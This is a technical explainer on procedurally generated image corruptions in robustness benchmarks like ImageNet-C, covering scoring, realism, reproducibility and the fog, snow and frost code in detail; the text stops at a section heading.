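# Procedurally generated image corruptions in robustness benchmarks: realism and reproducibility

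## What is a corruption benchmark, and what do realism and reproducibility mean in one?

A corruption benchmark tests computer-vision models on ordinary photographs that a program has degraded, for instance by adding noise, blur, fog or snow. The tester counts how often a model still gives the right answer. The best-known example, ImageNet-C, comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet-C uses degraded versions of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection on which researchers train and compare image classifiers. Other groups have since built similar benchmarks for object detection, driving scenes and video. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), for example, applies twelve synthetic corruptions to clips that video-reasoning models must answer questions about.

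### Why a program degrades the pictures

Developers train most vision models on clear, well-lit images, but cameras on cars also record in bad weather and at night. Real photographs of these conditions are the obvious test material, but they are expensive to collect and label. To build *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool recorded several days of driving in Switzerland, and professional annotators then marked the object class of every pixel they could make out. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or roughly 13,000 hours for all 4,006 images. Existing datasets contained few suitable images. Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 23 foggy scenes among the 10,000 finely annotated images of BDD100K, a large driving dataset. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) attributes the shortage of foggy images partly to the rarity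 of fog and partly to the difficulty of labelling them, and its own test set of dense fog has sixteen images.

When a program adds fog to a clear photograph, the foggy image needs no new labels because the objects in it haven't moved. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made 550 foggy street scenes this way and reused the pixel labels of the clear originals.

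Control is as important a reason as cost for using synthetic corruptions. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) studies systems that work out a camera's path from its video (monocular SLAM). It points out that in real recordings of bad weather, the weather changes together with the route, the traffic, and the camera's response and motion, so a larger error has several possible causes. Adding synthetic rain changes only the images, while the route and the true path stay fixed. Synthetic corruptions also allow testing without waiting for real examples. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing for safety-critical uses often has to happen before anyone has collected meaningful operational data, and that dangerous cases stay rare even afterwards.

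### Corruption functions and corruption robustness

Let $x$ be a clean image and $y$ its label. A corruption function $c$ takes $x$, a severity $s$ that sets how strong the damage is, and a random draw $r$, which is the set of random numbers used for that image. It returns a degraded image $c(x, s, r)$, and the tester keeps the label $y$. Two images with the same severity and different draws have fog of the same strength in different shapes. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, fixes the draw. Procedural generation means making a pattern such as fog from an algorithm and random numbers, without using a photograph of fog. Some corruptions have no random part. For example, JPEG compression at a given quality always turns the same image into the same result, so the output doesn't depend on $r$.

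Corruption benchmarks assume that the clean image's label still applies after corruption, but this assumption can fail. One ImageNet-C corruption, the elastic transform, stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. For a classifier, the label still applies because a stretched frog is still a frog. But an object detector must also locate the frog, and Becker, Weiss and colleagues note in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) that the annotations from the clean image no longer line up with the stretched one. Part of the measured loss in performance then comes from the misaligned annotations.

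Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as its average accuracy over corruptions. With severity and random draw written out, that is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s,r}\Big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x,s,r)) = y\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution the clean images come from. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case instead: the accuracy left when an attacker picks, for this particular model, the most harmful change $\delta$ below a small size limit $b$, or $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Fog is not aimed at anybody's network, so for corruptions an average makes more sense.

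In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but nobody has those frequencies. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges this uncertainty and takes the plain mean of accuracy over all the corruption sets. ImageNet-C also gives every corruption type equal weight. A model therefore gets the same summary score whether it is used with a harbour camera exposed to fog every week or a warehouse camera that is never exposed to it.

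### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose fifteen corruption types in four families and gave each type five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation set. They added four more types, one per family, for researchers to use while developing a method.

| Family | Test types | Extra type for development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
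| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each corruption type represents something that happens to cameras or image files. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied each corruption between images at the same severity, since real conditions vary. For example, the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, produces different fog for every image.

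The benchmark applies every corruption to every validation image, so differences between the photographs cannot explain a gap between a model's fog and blur scores. Some later benchmarks apply different corruptions to different images. *GRAPE-Bench* applies rain, snow, night and fog to 3,000 groups of questions from one video collection, and its other eight corruption types to 7,841 groups from four others. It uses a single strength setting for each type.

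People usually trust severity numbers too much. Becker and colleagues applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and compared each result with its original using PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure in decibels where a higher figure means a closer match. At severity 3, Gaussian noise scores 15.8 dB and pixelation 24.5 dB, so the same severity number can mean different strengths. With the elastic transform, images are closer to the originals at severity 3 (18.7 dB) than at severity 2 (12.8 dB). PSNR does not measure how hard a picture is to recognise, as Becker and colleagues note, but the severity numbers from 1 to 5 are still program settings whose meaning changes from one corruption to the next.

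The protocol's central rule is that a model should not be trained on the corruptions used to test it. An earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), prohibited training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages such training and requires researchers to state it clearly if they do it. Training with other distortions and standard augmentation (cropping, mirroring) is still allowed. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how models cope with corruptions they have not met before, as people cope with a new photo filter. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not carry over to other kinds, so a model trained on the fifteen corruption types in the benchmark will look more robust than it is.

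That rule has become hard to follow in spirit. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, observe that training sets scraped from the web already contain blurred and JPEG-damaged pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruption types are now familiar to models trained on those sets. Recent models score close to the ceiling on benchmarks of that generation, and we can't tell from the score alone whether a model is generally robust or was exposed to similar corruptions during training. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions to avoid this problem.

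### The scores: CE, mCE and relative mCE

Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, and a plain average of errors would let the harder corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, that is, the share of images for which its first guess is wrong. The corruption error and its mean over the fifteen types are

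$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. Any other baseline would do, as Hendrycks and Dietterich remark.

A model can earn a low mCE just by being good at clean photographs. To isolate the damage that corruption does, they subtract the clean error first:

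$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)},$$

and the mean of this over the fifteen types is the relative mCE.

Averaged over the severities, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier, about 54%, so ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is 66%. On clean images, their error rates are 43.5% and 23.9%. Fog therefore raises AlexNet's error rate by 38 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 30, which gives a relative corruption error of 79%. Over all fifteen corruption types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but by the relative measure, corruption raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption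 robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

The range of corruption types also affects the score. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added a noise-removal step before ResNet-50, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the step probably also removed fine detail from images with other corruptions. A benchmark with only noise corruptions would probably not have revealed this problem.

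### Three senses of realism

People who call ImageNet-C's fog unrealistic may mean different things. *Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics* (Ferwerda, 2003) addresses the same ambiguity in graphics by distinguishing three kinds of realism, each with its own criteria. For corruption benchmarks, the useful distinction is between whether an image looks real, whether it obeys the laws of optics, and whether scores on it predict anything.

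Visual realism is the degree to which a corrupted image looks like a photograph taken in the real condition. Ruck and colleagues tested this with 40 clear-day driving images, using rule-based libraries and generative image editors to simulate fog, rain, snow or night. A jury of three vision-language models accepted or rejected each result, and a separate statistical test compared the edited images with real bad-weather photographs. The jury accepted the best generative editor's images about 3.6 times as often as those of the best rule-based library. Neither measure shows whether the added fog thickens correctly with distance, or whether a driving model would make the same mistakes as in real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, states this kind of limit unusually clearly. Its synthetic rain and snow must match real weather on a few appearance statistics, but the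 paper states that this check does not test whether model rankings carry over to natural weather.

Physical fidelity is the degree to which a corruption follows the optics of the real condition. In real fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object falls with the object's distance, so a faithful program needs the distance to everything in the scene. Sakaridis and colleagues had to estimate those distances for their street photographs from stereo images, and the raw estimates had large holes and errors. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) instead used 25,000 computer-rendered scenes in which every distance is exact. The fog in these scenes follows the optics, but the streets are not photographs. Models trained on them could still do better in real fog than models trained on real photographs with poorer distance data. This result concerns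 training and doesn't show whether a test on rendered streets would rank models correctly.

Predictive validity means that scores on the synthetic test predict scores in real conditions, or at least the ranking of models there. Corruptions can have it without looking realistic. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It reports a very strong correlation between their mean performance over all the common corruptions, at severity 3, and their performance on the real bad-weather images of ACDC. Much of that mean comes from noise, blur and compression, which look nothing like a snowy road. The corruptions that imitate weather do not all predict well on their own. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that performance under synthetic snow correlates strongly with performance on ACDC,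 while performance under synthetic fog correlates only weakly.

### Three senses of reproducibility

"Reproducible" also has no settled meaning across the sciences, as Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis found in *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2016). Gundersen, in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), separates three degrees: a repeated experiment may give the same outcome, a different outcome that supports the same analysis and interpretation, or only the same conclusion by another analysis. His definition, quoted in *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), requires independent investigators to reach the same conclusion when working from the original documentation. In a corruption benchmark, a program generates the test images and may generate them afresh each time, so it helps to ask separately whether a second laboratory gets the same images, the same score and the same conclusion.

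Two readers can draw different conclusions from identical ImageNet-C files and error rates. One can call ResNet-50 more robust than AlexNet based on its mCE of 76.7%, while the other calls it slightly less robust based on its relative mCE of 105.0%. Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), a summary of the article by Goodman and colleagues, describes the general problem that scientists who agree on the findings may still draw different conclusions from them.

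Different images can also produce nearly the same score. If a laboratory reruns the fog program with a new seed, every picture gets a different fog pattern. Some predictions will change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but over thousands of pictures these changes may cancel out and leave the error rate almost unchanged.

Two tests can support the same conclusion even when their images and scores differ. Thomas and colleagues compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, by how far the estimated camera path deviates from the true one. DROID-SLAM's error was 17.96 metres smaller on a German driving route with synthetic rain and altered contrast, and 16.40 metres smaller on a different route in real rain. The absolute errors are not comparable, since road, camera and motion all differ, but an engineer choosing a tracker for rain would pick DROID-SLAM from either test.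 In this sense, predictive validity is a kind of reproducibility, because real conditions reproduce the conclusion of the synthetic test.

### The trade-off to be tested

All this leaves a question with two halves. Does added realism cost control and repeatability, and does it buy better predictions?

Realism plausibly makes corruptions harder to control. Physically faithful fog depends on distance estimates that may be wrong, and Ruck and colleagues, who produced convincing weather with generative editors, set aside the question of how reliably an editor produces the condition the tester specified. It is less clear whether realism helps a benchmark predict which system will do better in real conditions. Thomas and colleagues found that simple image-level corruptions favoured DPVO in 30 of 43 comparisons, while corruptions that take account of scene geometry favoured DROID-SLAM in all 33.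 DROID-SLAM also did better in real rain and on a real winter morning. On a real evening, however, DPVO won by 10.85 metres, although DROID-SLAM had done better at every tested severity of the geometry-aware low-light corruption. The plain brightness change, about the crudest corruption in the set, had favoured DPVO, but this match may be luck because each real condition was tested on a single drive.

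## How does a program make fog, snow and frost?

A short Python script generates the weather effects in ImageNet-C. It crops a photograph to size, passes it to a corruption function with a severity level, and saves the result. Fog, snow and frost each have their own function, which generates a pattern (or, for frost, loads one from a file) and combines it with the photograph by simple arithmetic on brightness values, without analyzing what the photograph shows.

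The steps and severity values below come from YAMLE, a Python machine-learning package that contains an adaptation of the original ImageNet-C repository (hendrycks/robustness). The adaptation has three stated changes: it handles several image sizes, leaves out an adversarial-attack routine, and no longer uses Wand, a Python interface to the ImageMagick graphics program, for motion blur. Of the weather effects, only snow uses motion blur.

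The port can be checked against an older script that makes the 64-pixel edition of ImageNet-C. The script is in Ali Borji's GitHub repository *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), which was made for a study of a different photo collection. Its save path leads to a user folder called "dan", so it is probably Dan Hendrycks's own script with Borji's edits. Apart from those edits and the motion blur, its formulas for fog, snow and frost match YAMLE's, as do all fifteen of its severity settings for the three effects. This check covers only 64-pixel images. YAMLE has separate settings for full-size images, which are 224 pixels wide, but its fog and frost functions stop with an error at that size. The fog function needs a texture whose width is a power of two, and the frost function has no case for large images. Trimming a 256-pixel texture to 224 and using the frost photographs at their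 original size avoids both errors.

The code shows how the test images were made, but it is not the official test. According to the repository's README, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, using the finished image files is strongly preferable to corrupting images in memory. Those files are lightly compressed JPEGs, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, so a foggy image also has slight compression damage. The script for 64-pixel images saves them at JPEG quality 85.

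### The fog texture

The diamond-square algorithm, which makes the fog pattern, began as a method for generating artificial terrain. Fournier, Fussell and Carpenter introduced the idea at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 1982. Mountains are roughly fractal, meaning they are rough at many scales, with small ridges on the sides of large ones. Diamond-square imitates this roughness by fixing a few heights far apart and then filling the gaps with smaller and smaller random bumps. To make fog, ImageNet-C uses the heights as brightness values. According to a comment in its code, its version of the algorithm is modeled on a map generator.

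The method repeats two steps on a square grid:

1. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners, plus a random offset.
2. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its four nearest known points (two corners and two square centres), plus a random offset.

The known points are now half as far apart. The program shrinks the range of the offsets and repeats the process until every pixel has a height.

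Textbook versions begin with four separate corner heights. ImageNet-C stores one corner, sets it to zero, and wraps the grid around so that the first column follows the last. All four corners of the big square are therefore the same point on the first pass.

A grid of four by four pixels is small enough to fill by hand. The code draws its first offsets from between −10,000 and 10,000, so let the unit be a thousand and the range −10 to 10. The corner is 0. The centre is the average of four zeros plus an offset of, say, 8, which makes 8. The midpoint of the top side has the corner on its left and right and, because of the wrapping, the centre both above and below it. Its average is 4, and an offset of −6 brings it to −2. The midpoint of the left side also averages 4, and an offset of 2 makes it 6. After one pass the grid looks like this:

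$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdot & -2 & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 6 & \cdot & 8 & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

At severity 1 the offsets now shrink to a quarter, between −2.5 and 2.5. The empty point in the second row and second column lies between 0, −2, 6 and 8. Their average is 3, and an offset of 1 makes it 4. The three other square centres also average 3, and offsets of −2, 2 and −1 turn them into 1, 5 and 2. Then come the side midpoints. The second point of the top row has 0 and −2 beside it, 4 below it and (wrapping round) 5 above it. That averages 1.75, and an offset of −0.75 makes it 1. Seven more such points complete the grid on the left:

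$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -2 & -1 \\ 2 & 4 & 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 7 & 8 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 & 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.0 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.8 & 0.9 & 1.0 & 0.7 \\ 0.6 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

To get the grid on the right, the program subtracts the lowest height and divides by the new maximum, so the texture always runs from 0 to 1. The function's description wrongly gives the range as 0 to 255. A 256-pixel texture needs eight passes and 65,535 random offsets, one for every pixel except the corner.

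The fog's smoothness depends on how quickly the offsets shrink. The code sets a variable called "wibble" to 100 and divides it by a decay setting after every pass. Each offset is wibble multiplied by a random number between −wibble and wibble, so the offset range grows with the square of wibble. A decay of 2 therefore cuts the offsets to a quarter at each finer scale, and a decay of 1.4, the setting for severity 5, cuts them to about half (1/1.96). A comment in the code describes each new height as the mean of its neighbours plus wibble, which would lead a reader to expect a decay of 2 to halve the offsets.

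This makes the milder fog very smooth. Fractal terrain is usually made by multiplying the offsets by a factor between 1/2 and 1 each time the spacing halves. The fog's factor is near the low end of that range only at severity 5. At severities 1 and 2, the offsets for points 16 pixels apart are only 1.6% as large as the first ones, and finer bumps are practically invisible.

A well-known flaw of diamond-square is that it leaves horizontal and vertical creases in the surface. They form because the largest offsets all fall on a coarse rectangular grid and a point's height never changes once it is set. Later offsets can partly hide the creases, but with a decay of 2 these offsets are tiny, so the creases should be easiest to see in the mildest fog.

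The same arithmetic limits how much the fog's overall layout can vary. The first pass draws three random heights. At severities 1 and 2, every later offset is at most a quarter as large, so these three heights determine most of what a viewer would notice. Although each image gets its own fog, the thickest and thinnest patches will usually lie near the centre of the picture, the middle of a side or a corner.

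Perlin noise is the best-known alternative for textures of this kind. Ken Perlin developed it in 1983 because he was frustrated with the machine-like look of computer graphics. It assigns a random slope to every point of a grid and blends the slopes smoothly in between. One layer has bumps of roughly one size, so a cloud texture needs several layers on finer and finer grids, but a program can compute any single point without filling in the rest, and the image can have any size. The directions of the grid are visible in Perlin noise too, though less so in simplex noise, the successor that Perlin designed in 2001. For ImageNet-C, the choice between these methods probably matters less than the formula that combines the texture with the photograph, since that formula would be the same with any texture.

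### From texture to fog

Let $x$ be the photograph, with brightness values from 0 to 1, $P$ the texture, $c$ the fog strength for the chosen severity, and $m$ the highest value anywhere in the photograph. The code adds $cP$ to every pixel and all three colour channels, then scales the result back down:

$$\text{output} = (x + cP)\,\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

Write $a$ for $m/(m+c)$. Then $c/(m+c)$ equals $1-a$, and the formula becomes

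$$\text{output} = a\,x + (1-a)\,m\,P.$$

The foggy image is a weighted average of the photograph and a grey texture whose brightest possible value is $m$. The code clips values to the range from 0 to 1, but this never changes a foggy image, because an average of two values no larger than $m$ can't exceed $m$.

Most photographs contain at least one nearly white pixel, so $m$ is usually close to 1. The table uses $m = 1$ and YAMLE's values for full-size images. The last column shows the size of the offsets at a spacing of 16 pixels, relative to the first offsets.

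| Severity | Fog strength $c$ | Weight of the photograph $a$ | Decay | Offsets at 16 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 13.3% |

Even the mildest fog, severity 1, removes 60% of the photograph's contrast by reducing its weight in the blended image to 0.40. By severity 5, the weight has only fallen to 0.25. Severities 3 and 4 have the same weight and differ only in texture, so any extra errors at severity 4 must come from patchier fog. Severity 2 has more fog than severity 1 but the same texture setting.

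The strength of each severity level also depends on image size. At 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10-C images, fog at severity 5 has a strength of 1.5 and keeps 40% of the photograph, the same as severity 1 at full size. At 64 pixels, severity 5 corresponds to severity 2 at full size. A complete description of a fog test therefore includes the image size as well as the severity.

A dark photograph gets thicker fog than a bright one at the same severity. Suppose the brightest pixel of a night scene is $m = 0.5$. At severity 1 the weight of the photograph is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, which a normally exposed photograph only reaches at severity 5. The fog is also dimmer, since it can't be brighter than 0.5. This dimming is sensible because fog at night has little light to scatter, but one street lamp in the frame is enough to raise $m$ to 1 and turn the fog white.

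The formula behaves most oddly in the gaps in the fog. Real fog lets more of the scene show through where it is thin, but in ImageNet-C the weight $a$ is the same for every pixel, whatever the texture value. At severity 1, a white wall with a value of 0.8 and a black cat with a value of 0.1 become 0.92 and 0.64 where the texture is 1, and 0.32 and 0.04 where it is 0. The difference between wall and cat falls from 0.7 in the original to 0.28 in both places, so the gap darkens the scene without making the cat any easier to make out. The wall in a gap, at 0.32, is even darker than the cat in the thickest fog, at 0.64.

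The optical equation for fog has the same form, a weighted average of scene light and airlight (the light that fog scatters towards the camera). In that equation the weight changes with distance and the airlight stays about the same across the picture, whereas ImageNet-C fixes the weight and varies the airlight. A model that does badly on ImageNet-C's fog has trouble with low contrast under uneven brightness, which is only part of the difficulty of real fog.

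### Snow

Snow takes more steps than fog, and each severity level sets seven numbers. The code first fills a layer the size of the photograph with Gaussian noise, which consists of random values that cluster around a mean. The mean rises with severity from 0.1 to 0.55, while the standard deviation stays at 0.3.

Single noisy pixels would be too small for snowflakes, so the program cuts out the middle of the layer and enlarges it. At severity 1, it makes the cutout three times as wide and tall, so each random value becomes a spot about three pixels wide. The program then turns everything below a threshold black, which leaves scattered bright spots.

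The expected number of spots depends on the settings. At severity 1, the threshold of 0.5 is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean of 0.1, so about 9% of Gaussian values exceed it. The central cut-out holds 75 by 75 random values, which leaves roughly 510 spots, some of them touching. At severity 5, the threshold of 0.85 is one standard deviation above the mean of 0.55, so about 16% of values exceed it.

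| Severity | Mean | Threshold | Share above threshold | Enlargement | Bright values, about | Blur spread (pixels) | Weight of the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 9% | 3 | 510 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 16% | 2 | 1,990 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 12% | 4 | 380 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 16% | 4.5 | 400 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 16% | 2.5 | 1,290 | 12 | 0.55 |

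These shares are nominal, because the program applies the threshold after enlarging the layer. It fills in the new pixels by averaging the random values around them, and averages vary less than single values do. Halfway between four random values, the standard deviation is half as large. At severity 5 the threshold is then two standard deviations above the mean, and only 2.3% of such pixels pass it. The real share of bright pixels is therefore well below 16%, and the spots are blobs around the highest random values with dark space between them.

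Neither the number of snowflakes nor their size increases at every severity level. Severity 2 has by far the most flakes, and the smallest. Severity 4 has the largest, but only a fifth as many. The threshold, which sets the minimum brightness of a spot before blurring, also varies. At severities 1 and 2 a spot can be a middling grey of 0.5, while at severity 3 every spot is at least 0.9. Severities 2 and 3 therefore produce different kinds of snowfall, and it isn't obvious which a classifier should find harder.

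Motion blur then smears the spots into streaks, as if the flakes had moved while the shutter was open. The smear is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 25 pixels at the other levels. Its Gaussian spread triples from 4 to 12 pixels, and the streaks become fainter because the same light covers a longer path. The program picks one blur angle at random for the whole image, from a range of 90 degrees. The 64-pixel script on GitHub blurs with ImageMagick, where that range centres on the vertical, so the snow falls straight down or at a slant of up to 45 degrees. The original repository also depends on Wand, a Python interface to ImageMagick, according to Ecosyste.ms. YAMLE's replacement for ImageMagick starts from a vertical smear instead of a horizontal one, so the same angles make its snow blow sideways.

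Before adding the streaks, the program whitens the scene. It computes a grey version $g$ of the photograph, brightens it to $1.5g + 0.5$, takes the larger of this and the original value at each pixel, and mixes the result with the photograph:

$$x' = w\,x + (1-w)\max(x,\; 1.5\,g + 0.5),$$

where $w$ is the weight in the last column of the table. The grey version has no colour, so the mixture also looks paler, roughly as a landscape does under an overcast sky.

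For a grey pixel, this comes to $1.1g + 0.1$ at severity 1 and $1.225g + 0.225$ at severity 5. Whitening therefore raises contrast slightly in the darker parts of the picture. Contrast is lost only in the bright parts, because the program later cuts values off at 1. At severity 5, every grey pixel above 0.63 turns pure white, even where no snowflakes are added. A polar bear therefore loses its outline against the ice, while a black bear in a dark wood stays visible. Fog affects the two images much more similarly because it reduces all contrast by the same factor.

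In the last step, the program adds the layer of streaks to the whitened scene twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the slant of the streaks, so the copies run parallel to the originals and the snowfall looks twice as dense without the program generating more streaks. It also makes the snow layer of every image symmetrical, with each streak at the top left matched by one at the bottom right. People are unlikely to notice this, and the published scores don't show whether a neural network could detect it.

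Small images also have their own settings here. At 64×64 pixels and severity 1, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.6% of the random values exceed it, or about 25 per image. At full size, the nominal share at severity 1 is fifteen times as high.

### Frost

The frost function is the simplest of the three. It loads a photograph of frost, cuts out a piece of the right size at a random position, and adds it to the image:

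$$\text{output} = p\,x + q\,F,$$

where $F$ is the piece of frost and both pictures now have values from 0 to 255. The weights $(p, q)$ for full-size images are (1, 0.4) at severity 1, then (0.8, 0.6), (0.7, 0.7), (0.65, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.75).

Frost is not strictly procedural, because no algorithm generates the ice crystals. The only random choices are which photograph to use and where to crop it. A frost image therefore needs three random whole numbers, while a fog texture needs 65,535 random numbers. The crystals in the photographs are real and have fine branching detail that the diamond-square algorithm could not produce.

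The code lists six frost photographs but uses only five. It picks a file by calling NumPy's random-integer function with the argument 5, which returns numbers from 0 to 4, so it never picks the sixth file, which is number 5. This is probably a mistake, and it appears in both YAMLE and the 64-pixel script. Pieces cut from the same photograph may overlap, so two test images can share some of the same frost crystals. Two images could share part of a fog or snow pattern only by an extraordinary coincidence.

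The two weights add up to 1.4 at severities 1 to 3 and to 1.35 at severities 4 and 5, whereas in the fog formula they add up to 1 (for $m = 1$). As a result, thick ice can completely hide a bright background, which fog never does. Take a sky of 220 behind ice of 200 at severity 5. The sum is 0.6 × 220 + 0.75 × 200, or 282, and the program cuts it off at 255. A cloud of 180 in the same sky comes to 258 and is also cut off at 255, so the cloud vanishes. Behind nearly clear glass, where the frost photograph is dark, with a value of 20 for example, sky and cloud come out at 147 and 123 and remain distinct.

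At severity 1, the program adds frost without dimming the photograph, so the scene looks almost unchanged through clear patches of glass. From severity 2 on, it also darkens the whole photograph, including the parts with no ice in front of them. Frost at these higher severities therefore tests tolerance to both an overlay and dimming.

For small images, the program first shrinks the frost photograph to 30% of its size for 64-pixel images and 20% for 32-pixel ones. Otherwise, a small image would show only a greatly magnified piece of a single crystal.

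### What the functions leave out

PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* is a packaged version of the code. The user supplies an image, a severity, and the name or number of a corruption, but cannot specify how far away things are, where the light comes from, or what kind of scene it is.

The synthetic fog's most serious gap is its lack of distance information. Real fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light with every metre. If it were thick enough to leave only 25% of the light from a dog two metres away, it would leave 0.4% of the light from a fence at eight metres. ImageNet-C's fog at severity 5 leaves 25% of the light from both. In many ImageNet photographs, the labelled object is close to the camera and fills much of the frame, so ordinary fog would hide the background while barely affecting the object. The synthetic fog obscures the object far more and the background far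 less. Which fog is harder for a classifier depends on how much the classifier relies on the background.

A flat overlay has the right geometry for frost, which Hendrycks and Dietterich meant to represent ice on a lens or a window. Such ice is in front of everything in the scene, near or far. The focus may still be wrong, since ice on the lens would be blurred in a picture of a distant street, but the function pastes in the crystals exactly as they appear in the frost photograph. Real ice also scatters the light that passes through it, but in the synthetic image the scene behind the crystals stays as sharp as before.

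The program doesn't model distance or occlusion when it adds snow. It draws every streak in front of every object, so no flake disappears behind a tree. The flakes don't block what is behind them either, because the program adds their brightness to the image, and the object behind shows through until the sum reaches white. The snow is therefore invisible against a white sky, whereas real flakes often look dark against a bright sky because they block some of its light.

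The program also doesn't simulate snow settling on surfaces. After a real snowfall, a parked car has a white roof and dark sides, snow hides the road markings, and the outline of a bench has changed. The whitening step brightens the car's roof, sides and underside by the same rule and leaves all outlines unchanged. This is partly an advantage for the benchmark. If snow buried the bench, "bench" might no longer be a fair label, and the tester would have to check the old labels before reusing them.

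None of the functions changes the lighting of the scene. A photograph taken on a sunny afternoon keeps its hard shadows when fog or falling snow is added, although both normally come with diffuse light. The fog and snow are neutral in colour even at sunset. The frost function adds the same pixel values at midnight as at noon, so the crystals seem to glow in a night scene.

ImageNet also has many classes of indoor objects, including the microwave oven, the toaster, the shower curtain and the space heater (Borji's repository has a copy of the class list). The snow corruption is applied to all of them. An object in a living room can plausibly sit behind a frosted window, but a toaster in a snowstorm doesn't represent any natural condition. A model's error on that picture still counts as much towards its snow score as an error on a snowplough.

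## What does a different random pattern on every image do to the score?

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each image its own fog because real fogs of equal thickness differ in shape. In YAMLE's version of the code, nine of the fifteen corruption types, including fog, have a random part.

| Corruption type | What the random draw decides |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | The change to each pixel value |
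| Frosted glass | Which neighbouring pixels swap places |
| Motion blur | The angle of the smear |
| Snow | Where the flakes are and how they slant |
| Frost | Which photograph of frost, and which part of it |
| Fog | The texture |
| Elastic transform | Where and how far the image stretches |
| Defocus, zoom, brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG | Nothing |

Randomness matters more for some types of corruption than for others. Gaussian noise on a 224×224 colour image uses 150,528 random numbers, so every image ends up about equally noisy. Motion blur uses only one, the angle, which can determine whether a picture stays recognisable. For example, diagonal stripes survive blur along their length but vanish under blur across them, and the 90-degree range of angles includes both directions.

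### How far can a new seed move the score?

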